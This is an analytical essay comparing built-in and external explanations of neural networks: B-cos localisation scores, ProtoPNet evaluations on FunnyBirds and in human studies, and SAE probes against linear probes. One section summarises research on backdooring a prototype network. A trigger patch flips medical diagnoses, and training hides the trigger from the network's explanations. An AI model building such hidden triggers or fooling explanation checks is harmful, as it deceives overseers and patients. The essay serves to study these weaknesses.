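Suppose a two-by-two grid contains a goldfinch, a bus, a teapot and a dog, and the explanation of "goldfinch" puts 6 units of positive attribution on the goldfinch, 1 on the bus, 2 on the teapot and 1 on the dog (the numbers are invented). The score is the goldfinch's share of the positive attribution, which is 6/10, or 60%. Negative attribution is ignored. A map that spread positive attribution evenly would score 25% on this grid and about 11% on a three-by-three grid.

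Böhle and colleagues made 500 grids from the images that each network classified correctly and most confidently. The network is therefore likely to still recognise the images inside a grid, but each network is tested on its own easiest images.

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended the work to more architectures in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. Because a transformer can combine information from the whole grid at once and was not trained on such images, they ran transformers on one window of the grid at a time. They also used two-by-two grids to save computation. Transformer scores are therefore not comparable with those of convolutional networks.

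### Splitting the published gap

The 2023 paper gives the built-in explanation's score and its lead over Integrated Gradients, both on the B-cos network and on the ordinary one. The other columns of this table come from subtraction. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Architecture | Built-in, B-cos network | Integrated Gradients, B-cos network | Integrated Gradients, ordinary network | Method effect | Model effect |
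|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 | 32.7 | 30.6 |
| VGG-11 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 | 26.4 | 38.1 |
| DenseNet-169 | 91.8 | 42.5 | 24.1 | 49.3 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 | 37.7 | 8.8 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem (two-by-two) | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 15.9 |

On ResNet-50, the headline gap of 63.3 points splits almost evenly between the effect of the model and that of the explanation method. Across the 23 networks in the paper, the model accounts for between about a fifth and three fifths of the gap, so the built-in explanation keeps a substantial advantage even when both methods explain the same network. The loss in accuracy varies more. The B-cos ResNet-50 is only 0.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one, but ConvNeXt-Tiny loses 5.0 points and the smallest transformer loses 10.3.

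The charts in both papers show Grad-CAM doing well, and LIME often does too, so the method effect would be smaller against the best external method than against Integrated Gradients. Böhle and colleagues object that Grad-CAM explains only the last part of a network, one layer out of 121 in DenseNet-121, and produces coarse maps. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 finding by Rao and colleagues that Grad-CAM performs much worse at earlier layers than at the last one. A ranking that applies Grad-CAM at the last layer and Integrated Gradients at the pixels therefore reflects the choice of layer as well as the method.

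### The final layer and its loss

The B-cos networks and the ordinary ones also differed in their loss, the quantity that training minimises. Böhle and colleagues trained theirs with binary cross-entropy (BCE), which asks a separate yes-or-no question about every class. The ordinary convolutional networks came ready-trained from Torchvision, a public library whose standard training script uses plain cross-entropy. Plain cross-entropy makes the classes compete for a total probability of 1, and it leaves something undetermined that matters for explanations. If one adds the same amount δ to every logit, the probabilities do not change:

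exp(y_c + δ) / Σ exp(y_k + δ) = exp(y_c) / Σ exp(y_k)

The final layer can therefore add the same evidence to all classes without affecting the loss. In the goldfinch example, suppose that it adds 5 units of attribution to each cell for every class. The goldfinch map becomes 11, 6, 7 and 6, and its score falls from 60% to 37%, although the network's predictions don't change. Gairola and colleagues constructed two final layers that always give the same probabilities. LRP explanations scored 65.7% with one and 11.9% with the other. With BCE, the layer can't add the same evidence to all classes without affecting the loss, because raising the logit of a wrong class increases it.

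To measure the effect, they froze trained networks and retrained only the final layer, once with each loss. These are the grid scores for ResNet-50 networks that had originally learned from labelled images:

| Network and explanation | Cross-entropy | BCE |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos, built-in | 15 | 87 |
| B-cos, Integrated Gradients | 24 | 86 |
| B-cos, Grad-CAM | 14 | 72 |
| Ordinary, Integrated Gradients | 14 | 28 |
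| Ordinary, Grad-CAM | 16 | 42 |
| Ordinary, LRP | 9 | 32 |

Accuracy hardly depended on the loss. With BCE, it rose from 72.4% to 73.7% for the B-cos network and from 75.5% to 75.6% for the ordinary one.

The loss does confound the original comparison. A B-cos network with BCE leads an ordinary network with cross-entropy by 87 − 14 = 73 points, if Integrated Gradients explains the ordinary one. Giving the ordinary network BCE too reduces the lead to 59, so the mismatch was worth 14 points. If both networks use cross-entropy, the lead is 1 point. The B-cos architecture has a large advantage on this test, but only in combination with the right loss. (Training a whole ordinary network with BCE, instead of just its last layer, might produce a different figure.)

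In this table, the model accounts for 58 points of the 59-point lead with BCE and the method for only 1, whereas the 2023 lead for ResNet-50 was split about equally between the two. It isn't clear why Integrated Gradients did so much better on the B-cos network this time. With cross-entropy, the built-in explanation does 9 points worse than Integrated Gradients on the same network. The claim that B-cos networks are easier to explain is therefore more secure than the claim that the built-in map is the best way to explain them.

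Even that second claim depends on how the network learned its features. Gairola and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained without labels by DINO, MoCo v2 and BYOL, again adding a final layer trained with BCE. The built-in explanations of the B-cos versions scored 80, 81 and 71, respectively. LRP, an external method, scored 92, 80 and 66 on the ordinary versions, which were also slightly more accurate. LRP therefore scored much higher with DINO, about the same with MoCo v2 and 5 points lower with BYOL. Böhle and Schiele, inventors of B-cos, took part in this study, which provides some of the best evidence against a general advantage for B-cos.

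The training of B-cos networks also suits the test. Some early versions learned an unintended solution in which they drew positive evidence for every class from the edges of the image and used the object itself as negative evidence against the wrong classes. The maps showed this correctly but were hard to read, and they would score badly because the test counts only positive attribution. Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets to encourage positive evidence from the object. This is a sensible way to get readable maps, but nobody had tuned the ordinary networks for the same purpose.

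### A closer pair from converted networks

A better comparison starts both networks from the same weights. Arya and colleagues did this when they converted ordinary classifiers into B-cos networks by removing the biases, raising B to 2 and fine-tuning. The map W(x)x scored 24.8% on the original ResNet-50 and 92.4% on the converted one. A version converted with B left at 1 scored 45.8%, with nearly the same accuracy (76.5% against 76.6%).

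These two converted versions share their starting weights and fine-tuning recipe, so a different loss is unlikely to explain the 46.6-point gap. The explanation method is also the same, so the whole gap comes from the models. On ResNet-18, the score rose steadily with B, from 33.8% at B = 1 to 68.1% at 1.25, 84.2% at 1.5 and 87.4% at 2. This rise is the strongest evidence that alignment, rather than an accident of training, makes the maps more focused.

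Other details mattered just as much. Keeping the biases cut the converted ResNet-18's score to 46.8% but made no real difference on ResNet-50. Restoring the usual batch normalisation, which subtracts an average as well as rescaling, cut the ResNet-18 score from 86.8% to 28.8% but lowered accuracy by only half a point.

Compared with B-cos networks trained from scratch, converted networks on average reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster and ended up 2.5 points more accurate. A stronger version of ResNet-50 fell from 80.9% to 77.3% when converted, but an unconverted copy given the same extra training fell to 77.7%, so most of the loss came from the training recipe. Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The converted model classified ImageNet photographs almost as well as the original without further training (59% against 60%), but did much worse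 at recognising models of car (37% against 54%).

However, this study compares the built-in explanations of converted networks with external explanations of the original networks. It leaves out external explanations of the converted networks, so it doesn't provide a new estimate of the effect of the explanation method.

### What a high localisation score says about faithfulness

The grid game assumes that a network finds its evidence for a class inside the picture of that class. If the network takes some evidence for "goldfinch" from a leaf in the dog picture, a faithful map must highlight the leaf and so loses points. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that scores rose when they counted only the pixels with the largest contributions. Conversely, a separate bird detector that drew a box around the goldfinch would score 100% without any information about the classifier.

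The contribution map of the B-cos network with a cross-entropy final layer adds up to the logit just as exactly as the BCE version's, but the cross-entropy network scores 15% and the BCE network 87%. The cross-entropy network scores low because its positive evidence for a class is spread over the whole grid, which the map shows accurately. The game is a good test of whether a map distinguishes between classes, which users need, and a map that highlighted the bus as evidence for the goldfinch would deserve suspicion. But a higher score may reflect a network whose evidence is less spread out instead of a more faithful explanation.

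An explanation can leave out an input's effect even when its contributions add up exactly to the output. For the B-cos unit with input (3, 4) and weights (1, 0), which outputs 1.8, the built-in explanation credits 1.8 to the first input and 0 to the second. But setting the second input to zero raises the output to 3, because the remaining input lines up perfectly with the weights. The second input had been lowering the output by 1.2, which the explanation leaves out because it treats the cosine factor as a fixed number. Input times gradient includes the change in that factor and assigns about 2.95 to the first input and −1.15 to the second, which also adds up to 1.8.

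The built-in map and input times gradient are both exact sums, so exactness is no reason to prefer either. On the B-cos network trained with BCE, the built-in map scored 87 and input times gradient scored 65, but this shows only that the built-in map's positive part is better localised. A test that removes parts of the image measures more directly what the network depends on. B-cos did well on the patch test of Hesse and colleagues, but that result also compared explanations of different networks.

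### Adding concepts to the map

A contribution map shows where the evidence is, but not what the network recognised there. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting a sparse autoencoder inside a B-cos network. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so every prediction passes through its latents, which serve as concepts. Because the later layers reduce to one matrix, the concepts' contributions add up to the logit. In one example, a "yellow" concept supplies 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". The autoencoder's encoder also has no biases, so one can trace each concept back to pixels just as exactly. A sparse autoencoder is normally an external method, but here it is part of the computation. The explanation is exact for this combined network, which differs from the original B-cos network wherever the reconstruction is imperfect.

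Parchami-Araghi and colleagues score the concepts with a measure of their own, the C²-score, which tests whether a concept picks out similar things in different images. It uses features from DINOv2, a separate vision model. For each image, the features are averaged with the concept's attribution map as weights, which gives a list of numbers E describing what the concept highlighted. The consistency of a concept is then

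Σ S(I) S(J) cos(E(I), E(J))

summed over pairs of different images I and J, where S is the concept's share of activation on each image. The final score is the average consistency of all concepts minus that of a random concept with random maps.

A new measure was reasonable, because existing ones rely on human labels for object parts and can't score unlabelled concepts, such as a ship's mast. The features come from an outside model, and the random control corrects for methods whose concepts each apply to only one class. But the C²-score evaluates a concept together with its pixel map. FaCT has fine-grained maps, whereas CRAFT, an external method that divides a trained network's activations into concepts, needs a separate technique to locate them in the image. A blurrier map mixes in background features, so two equally consistent concepts could get different scores. Running CRAFT on the same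 B-cos network, with B-cos maps for its concepts, would remove the difference in maps.

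## Prototype networks judged with synthetic birds and by people

Prototype networks also try to show what a classifier recognised, by pointing to similar patches in its training images. Chen, Li and colleagues built the best-known one, ProtoPNet, to identify bird species (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). Other researchers later compared its explanations with those from external methods, first by removing parts from computer-generated birds and then by asking people to use the explanations.

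### How ProtoPNet reaches a decision

A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of cells, each containing a list of numbers. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and every prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² between a prototype and each cell, and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

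The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. Each prototype's score comes only from its best-matching cell. For each species, the network then multiplies every prototype's score by a weight and adds the results. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a head prototype and its wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype.

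During training, Chen and colleagues replace each learned prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species. Because every prototype then comes from a real photograph, the explanation can show a patch of the bird being classified next to the training patch it resembles, such as one head beside another.

Chen and colleagues argued that their explanations were faithful because these scores are the terms of the sum that decides the species. Unlike external visualisations, they wrote, the explanations "are actually used during classification". They also argued that the explanations were understandable because ornithologists and radiologists compare new images with typical ones too. They measured accuracy, which was at most 3.5 points below that of the same networks without prototypes, but chose not to quantify interpretability, partly because the existing labelled data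 did not suit bird species. Instead, they relied on examples. Similar claims are still common. *COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype method built on a B-cos network as faithful by design, although it also tests the method by removing parts of the input.

As with ProtGNN, the graph network that compared molecules with prototypes, the sum is exact but is translated back into the input only approximately. ProtoPNet measures similarity between lists of numbers, which may not match what people see as similar. The box around the matching patch is also an approximation. Chen and colleagues draw it by enlarging the 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and enclosing the highest 5% of values. But each cell also contains information from surrounding parts of the photograph, which the box may leave out.

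### Birds with removable parts

For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They can re-render a bird without its beak and see how the network's output changes. Experimenters can't do this with photographs, so they usually cover pixels with a colour, blur or noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. As in the patch test, Hesse and colleagues trained every network on incomplete images, in this case of birds with missing parts.

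They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 on three properties:

- Completeness is high if the parts that the explanation calls important are enough to identify the species, and if removing them changes the prediction. An explanation could pass by naming every part, so half of the score depends on leaving out parts that don't matter.
- Correctness works like the patch test, with bird parts in place of patches. If ρ is the rank correlation between claimed importance and the drop in the species score, the result is (1 + ρ)/2. An explanation unrelated to the real effects would get about 0.5.
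- Contrastivity uses two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird. An explanation for either species should put more weight on the parts that this species shares. Guessing would again give about 0.5.

To compare attribution maps with prototypes, Hesse and colleagues wrote an "interface" that converts each explanation into an importance score for each bird part. For an attribution map, it adds up the values inside each part. For ProtoPNet, it fills each prototype's box with the similarity score times the weight, then adds up the boxes' values inside each part.

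They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation. The table shows eight of them.

| Explanation | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| LRP for transformers | ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
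| B-cos, built-in | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, built-in | ProtoPNet on ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Built-in methods came both first and close to last. BagNet led by 0.04, which is less than the 0.17 difference between Grad-CAM's scores on VGG16 and ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues ran no external method on the BagNet, B-cos or ProtoPNet networks, so nobody can tell how much of BagNet's lead comes from its explanation. BagNet also processes image windows separately, which suits a test that removes one part at a time, as it suited the patch test.

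The B-cos network beat Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50 by 0.01. Retraining the network changed the average by up to 0.039 for the methods that Hesse and colleagues checked, so the two are effectively tied. The B-cos network was also slightly less accurate, at 96% against 100%.

Another of their networks, X-DNN, gives a rough idea of how much the model contributes to the score. It is a ResNet-50 without bias terms, and its built-in explanation is input times gradient. That method scored 0.79 on X-DNN and 0.64 on the ordinary ResNet-50, so the 0.15 difference comes from the network.

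The interface also caused problems for external methods. The version of LIME in the test marks pixels only as important or unimportant, so the interface cannot rank the parts. Hesse and colleagues entered zeros for the missing correctness and contrastivity scores, which gave LIME an average of about 0.3 despite a completeness of 0.86 to 0.91.

### The boxes and a coding error

ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so the parts it rated highest tended to matter least. Random importances would have scored much higher. Hesse and colleagues attributed the result to poor localisation and to similarities that make little sense to people.

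Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, objected that the interface used boxes for ProtoPNet but detailed maps for most other methods. In one example, a box covered nearly the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, when the similarity map gave them 0. They proposed replacing the boxes with the similarity maps, multiplied by the same weights. In an erratum, they reported an error in the code that Hesse and colleagues had released for the ProtoPNet experiment. The table shows the effect of each change. The completeness and average scores in its last two columns are calculated from the published components.

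| ProtoPNet | As published | Error fixed, boxes | Error fixed, similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Fixing the error alone brings ProtoPNet level with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. With similarity maps, its correctness is higher than any of the 24 published scores. The original finding that ProtoPNet ranks parts badly was therefore mostly due to a mistake in the code. ProtoPNet's contrastivity is still far below the 0.98 of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50.

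Similarity maps don't improve every score. They lower the share of predictions that survive when only the "important" parts remain from 0.91 to 0.84. A box that covers most of the bird makes nearly every part important, and a bird with nearly all its parts is easy to recognise. Similarity maps are closer to the network's computation, but many users see the boxes, so it depends on whether one wants to test the computation or its presentation. Hesse and colleagues themselves warn that there may be no single correct interface and that comparisons between types of explanation are "not absolutely fair". (Rymarczyk and Zieliński develop prototype networks, so they have a side here too.)

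The corrected score may not hold for other networks. In their original experiments, with their own code and models, Opłatek and colleagues found a correctness of 0.73 for ProtoPNet on ResNet-50, but 0.48 on VGG19 and 0.49 on DenseNet-169. The last two scores are about what random importances would produce.

Hesse and colleagues also checked whether ProtoPNet matches bird parts of the same kind, such as a beak with a beak. Of 1,000 matched patches, only 510 touched the same kind of part as their prototype. About 26% touched no part of the bird except perhaps its plain body, and 18.5% contained four or five parts. This check also depends on the boxes, but that is reasonable here because "this looks like that" is a claim about the patches shown. ProtoPNet may rank the parts of a bird fairly well and still show comparisons that make no sense.

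### What people could do with the explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on people. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each step, it picks a branch by checking whether a prototype is present in the image, until it reaches a species. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

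In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes to make people rely on the explanations and not on what they already knew. These are the results for photographs of real birds, in per cent:

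| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct predictions | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Accepted wrong predictions | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Picked the correct class out of four | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |

The last row covers only images that the network classified correctly.

People accepted about 60% of the wrong predictions on average. The best method also differed between the two tasks. Grad-CAM, the only external method, was clearly best in the distinction task. But in the agreement task, people using Grad-CAM accepted correct predictions only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 20 points for ProtoPNet and 18 for BagNet. On ImageNet photographs, which show all kinds of objects, the gap was 16 points for Grad-CAM and 2 for BagNet. I would not base a general ranking of built-in and external methods on these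 numbers, and Kim and colleagues do not offer one.

Another task measured whether people could identify the network's prediction, right or wrong. When the network was wrong, 53.6% of answers with Grad-CAM identified its prediction, but only 26.4% identified the correct class. So Grad-CAM helped people somewhat in identifying the prediction but barely helped them notice that it was wrong.

BagNet did worse, although its explanation is completely faithful. The network chooses the class whose heat map has the largest total, so a participant only has to find the map with the most red. Even when the network was right, participants found that map only 50.4% of the time, probably because the maps for the leading classes look alike.

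Tasks with a right answer are a fairer test than asking people which explanation they like. People tend to prefer plausible explanations, and a clear picture of a matching beak is plausible whether or not the network used it. People also judge their own understanding poorly. Participants rated theirs between "fair" and "good", and lowered their ratings after seeing their scores. They still wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

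Even so, someone might pick the right class by choosing the tidiest heat map, without learning anything about the network. Kim and colleagues describe a stricter design by Fel and colleagues, in which people study examples of a model's predictions with explanations, then predict its output on new images without any explanation. To succeed, people must have learned something that applies to new cases, whatever form the explanation took.

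Kim and colleagues also had to simplify the prototype methods. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions, judging for themselves whether each prototype was present. This task differs from choosing between four finished heat maps. For ProtoPNet, the researchers showed the matching patches but left out most of the technical detail. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the activation values and separates the prototypes by class, although many prototype networks combine them. The simplifications may have helped participants or deprived them of useful information, and the study can't show which. Each method also explained a different network, as in FunnyBirds.

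Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's own similarity scores (0.06) and no statistically significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. Simplification is less likely to explain this result.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) exploited this gap between similarity in the network's representations and similarity as people see it. They trained ProtoViT, a transformer-based version of ProtoPNet, on birds, then searched car photographs for the patches whose internal representations were closest to each prototype. They replaced the bird prototypes with these car patches and retrained the last layer.

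The best of the three manipulated networks still classified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before the attack. The smallest fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation, the strongest evidence for a least auklet is that its eye resembles a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. The network does use that score, so the explanation is faithful in Chen and colleagues' sense. But the classifier uses only the prototype's numbers, and the picture shown with them can be almost any image that produces similar numbers.

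The second attack, on a prototype network called PIP-Net, is harder for a user to notice than the first. Baniecki and Biecek trained the network to change its diagnosis of skin lesions and bone X-rays whenever a small trigger patch appeared in a corner of the image. They also trained it to keep its internal representation of the altered image close to that of the original, so that the explanation would not highlight the trigger. On skin lesions, the best version of the attack changed 91% of diagnoses when the trigger was present and reduced accuracy on normal images by only 0.1 points. On X-rays, the success rate was between 75% and 84%.

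Both attacks require full access to the model or its training, so they don't show that an honestly trained prototype network gives false explanations. They also don't show that external methods are safer. Baniecki and Biecek cite a larger literature on fooling external methods, either by changing heat maps with tiny alterations to the image or by retraining a model to hide what it relies on. But they didn't attack external explanations of comparable networks, so they have no score to compare. They conclude that prototype networks offer no stronger guarantee than external explanations of a black box and may give users false confidence. They expect concept bottlenecks to be harder to manipulate because people label the concepts, but they did not test this.

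### Newer comparisons of parts and people

*EPIC* (2025) and *ProDG* (2026) describe ways to add prototype explanations to networks that are already trained. EPIC's participants saw explanations for the network's two leading classes and chose between them more accurately than chance. ProDG's participants beat chance on ImageNet when choosing between explanations based on the network's leading classes and explanations based on random classes, which is probably an easier task. With such methods, researchers could compare built-in and external prototypes directly, and the result wouldn't depend on whether people find heat maps or prototypes easier to read.

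Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) come closer to a comparison on equal terms in *DisParQ*. DisParQ describes an image with at most 16 part concepts, and the later layers get all their information through them. The main competitors include several sparse autoencoders trained on the same frozen network, and each also gets 16 concepts per image. One test gives each method a part of a bird, such as a beak, to find in other photographs. DisParQ's first result was correct up to 5.9 percentage points more often than the best competitor's. The shared network makes this comparison more informative than most, but Pardyl and colleagues designed the test themselves, and it suits a method that assigns each location to exactly one concept.

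In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much evidence bypasses the highlighted parts in transformers, where attention mixes information from the whole image. They processed each highlighted region without the rest of the image. On photographs of birds, the accuracy of a transformer version of ProtoPNet fell from 82.9% to 42.6%, and that of ProtoViT from 82.5% to 0.7%. Unfamiliar inputs caused part of the drop, but after retraining under the same restriction the networks reached only 54.3% and 15.4%.

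They also removed parts from the photographs and compared the effects with the importance each explanation had assigned to those parts. The rank correlation was 0.17 for ProtoPNet and 0.94 for their own model, IsoPartFormer, which processes each part separately. ProtoPNet's corrected score on FunnyBirds corresponds to a correlation of 0.66 with similarity maps, but that test used a convolutional network and cartoon birds.

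IsoPartFormer has a clear home-field advantage, because its design keeps the parts independent and a model with independent parts scores higher on this test. A better comparison uses the same model with and without that restriction. Letting it mix information from the whole image raised accuracy from 91.9% to 92.6% but lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.31. This is good evidence that separating the parts makes the explanations more faithful. It doesn't show that built-in explanations are better than external ones, since the part-removal test included no external method.

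Their pilot study with 33 people did include an external method, Grad-CAM. Participants picked the correct bird out of four in 43.4% of cases with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer, another part-based network. They predicted the network's decision in 51.5% of cases with IsoPartFormer, 46.5% with ProtoViT and 38.4% with Grad-CAM. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only with PDiscoFormer. The percentages fit 99 answers per method, or three per person. If that is right, IsoPartFormer beat Grad-CAM by three answers in picking the correct bird.

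## Sparse autoencoder features against ordinary probes as classifiers

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are both external methods, and researchers can apply them to the same activations of the same model. Comparisons between them therefore avoid the main weakness of the prototype studies, where each explanation came from a different network. A test can still favour one method through the choice of task, the tuning or a weak baseline. The task here is to use a language model's activations to classify text, for example by deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player.

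### How an SAE probe works

An ordinary probe fits a weighted sum to the activations themselves, while an SAE probe fits one to a few latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built theirs in three steps. They ran the language model on each text and passed the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) through the SAE's encoder. This gave between 16,000 and a million latent values, nearly all of them zero. They then used the labels to choose k latents, by calculating for each latent i

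|average zᵢ on positive examples − average zᵢ on negative examples|

and keeping the k latents with the largest differences. Finally, they fitted logistic regression, the usual classifier for linear probes, to those k values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one latent averages 4.0 for basketball players and 0.5 for other athletes, while another averages 2.0 and 1.9. The differences are 3.5 and 0.1, so the first latent is a much better candidate. Kantamneni and colleagues used k = 16 for probes that people can read easily and k = 128 for better performance.

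The encoder computes the latents from the activations, so an SAE probe cannot have more information than an ordinary probe, and it usually has less. But with 20 labelled examples and thousands of activations per token, an ordinary probe can find many weighted sums that fit the examples by accident. If the SAE's latents match the concepts the model uses, a probe restricted to a few of them should find fewer of these accidental fits.

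### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

The early evidence was encouraging. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* from experiments at Anthropic on separating harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic datasets and on one labelled "human". The activations came from the middle layer of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. Training the SAEs on extra biology text improved the SAE classifiers on all but the human data.

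A prompt has many tokens, so a classifier needs some way to combine them. Bricken and colleagues tried using only the last token. They also tried max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value across the prompt. With max-pooling, SAE classifiers beat classifiers on raw activations on every synthetic dataset. On the human data, classifiers on raw Sonnet activations did slightly better.

The SAE's clearest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The classifier using SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the one using raw activations. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

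The raw activations were max-pooled too, but max-pooling suits latents much better. Suppose a model represents a concept as the difference between two activations, h₁ − h₂, and a latent computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). One prompt has two tokens with activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the concept is present at the first token. Another has (2, 2) and (0, 0), so the concept is absent. Max-pooling the raw activations gives (2, 2) for both prompts, so no probe can tell them apart. Max-pooling the latent gives 2 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. Bricken and colleagues suggested that more flexible pooling might help with both latents and raw activations, but did not try it.

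Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also reported that SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. Their SAE probes pooled latents over all tokens, used the whole dictionary and reduced each latent to on or off. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the ordinary probes used only one token.

### The test on 113 datasets

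Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to test SAEs on more tasks and against stronger competing methods. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a tweet is happy and whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was Google's Gemma-2-9B, for which a public collection called Gemma Scope provides trained SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the SAE probes with five methods that used raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation (PCA), nearest neighbours (which classifies a text by its most similar training examples), XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each of the five.

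They expected ordinary probes to win with plenty of balanced data, so they added four harder conditions:

- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance: positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- Label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- Distribution shift: on eight tasks, the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

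Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much SAE probes help someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. They took the five ordinary methods, picked the one with the highest AUC on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training) and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes, picked again by validation AUC and recorded how much the test AUC changed. They call this the "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow. Picking by validation AUC avoids the problem of trying many SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test score, which may have won by luck.

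The invented numbers below show how it works on three datasets. Each pair gives the validation AUC first and the test AUC second.

| Dataset | Best ordinary method | SAE probe | Choice with both available | Change in test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.92 | SAE probe | +0.03 |
| B | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.86 | SAE probe | −0.03 |
| C | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.92 | ordinary method | 0 |

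The average change is zero, so the SAE probe adds nothing. Someone who chose by test score would pick the SAE probe on A and C and the ordinary method on B, and report an average gain of 0.02.

In normal conditions, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data it picked SAE probes more often, for up to 40 datasets, but performance did not improve meaningfully at any level of scarcity or imbalance. The procedure depends on validation data that resemble the test data, and with noisy labels or a distribution shift they don't. For those conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression, which did better on average. Results were similar on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, although they did not repeat the distribution-shift test on it.

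An SAE probe for the phrase "living room" shows how such probes can fail under distribution shift. A single latent detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it does not respond to the French phrase. Bricken and colleagues found the opposite with translated prompts. They tested a single topic with a different SAE, trained on extra biology text, so their result may hold for that case but not in general. Ordinary probes can also fail under a shift. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

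The experiment had small biases both for and against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the ordinary methods did best there, although an SAE may represent some concepts more clearly at another layer. They also used test scores to choose the SAEs and values of k, which slightly favours the SAEs. Adding several SAE probes at once gives the selection procedure more chances to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. But the SAE probes still did worse when the researchers compared test scores directly, so this selection procedure did not cause the negative result.

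### Early advantages and stronger baselines

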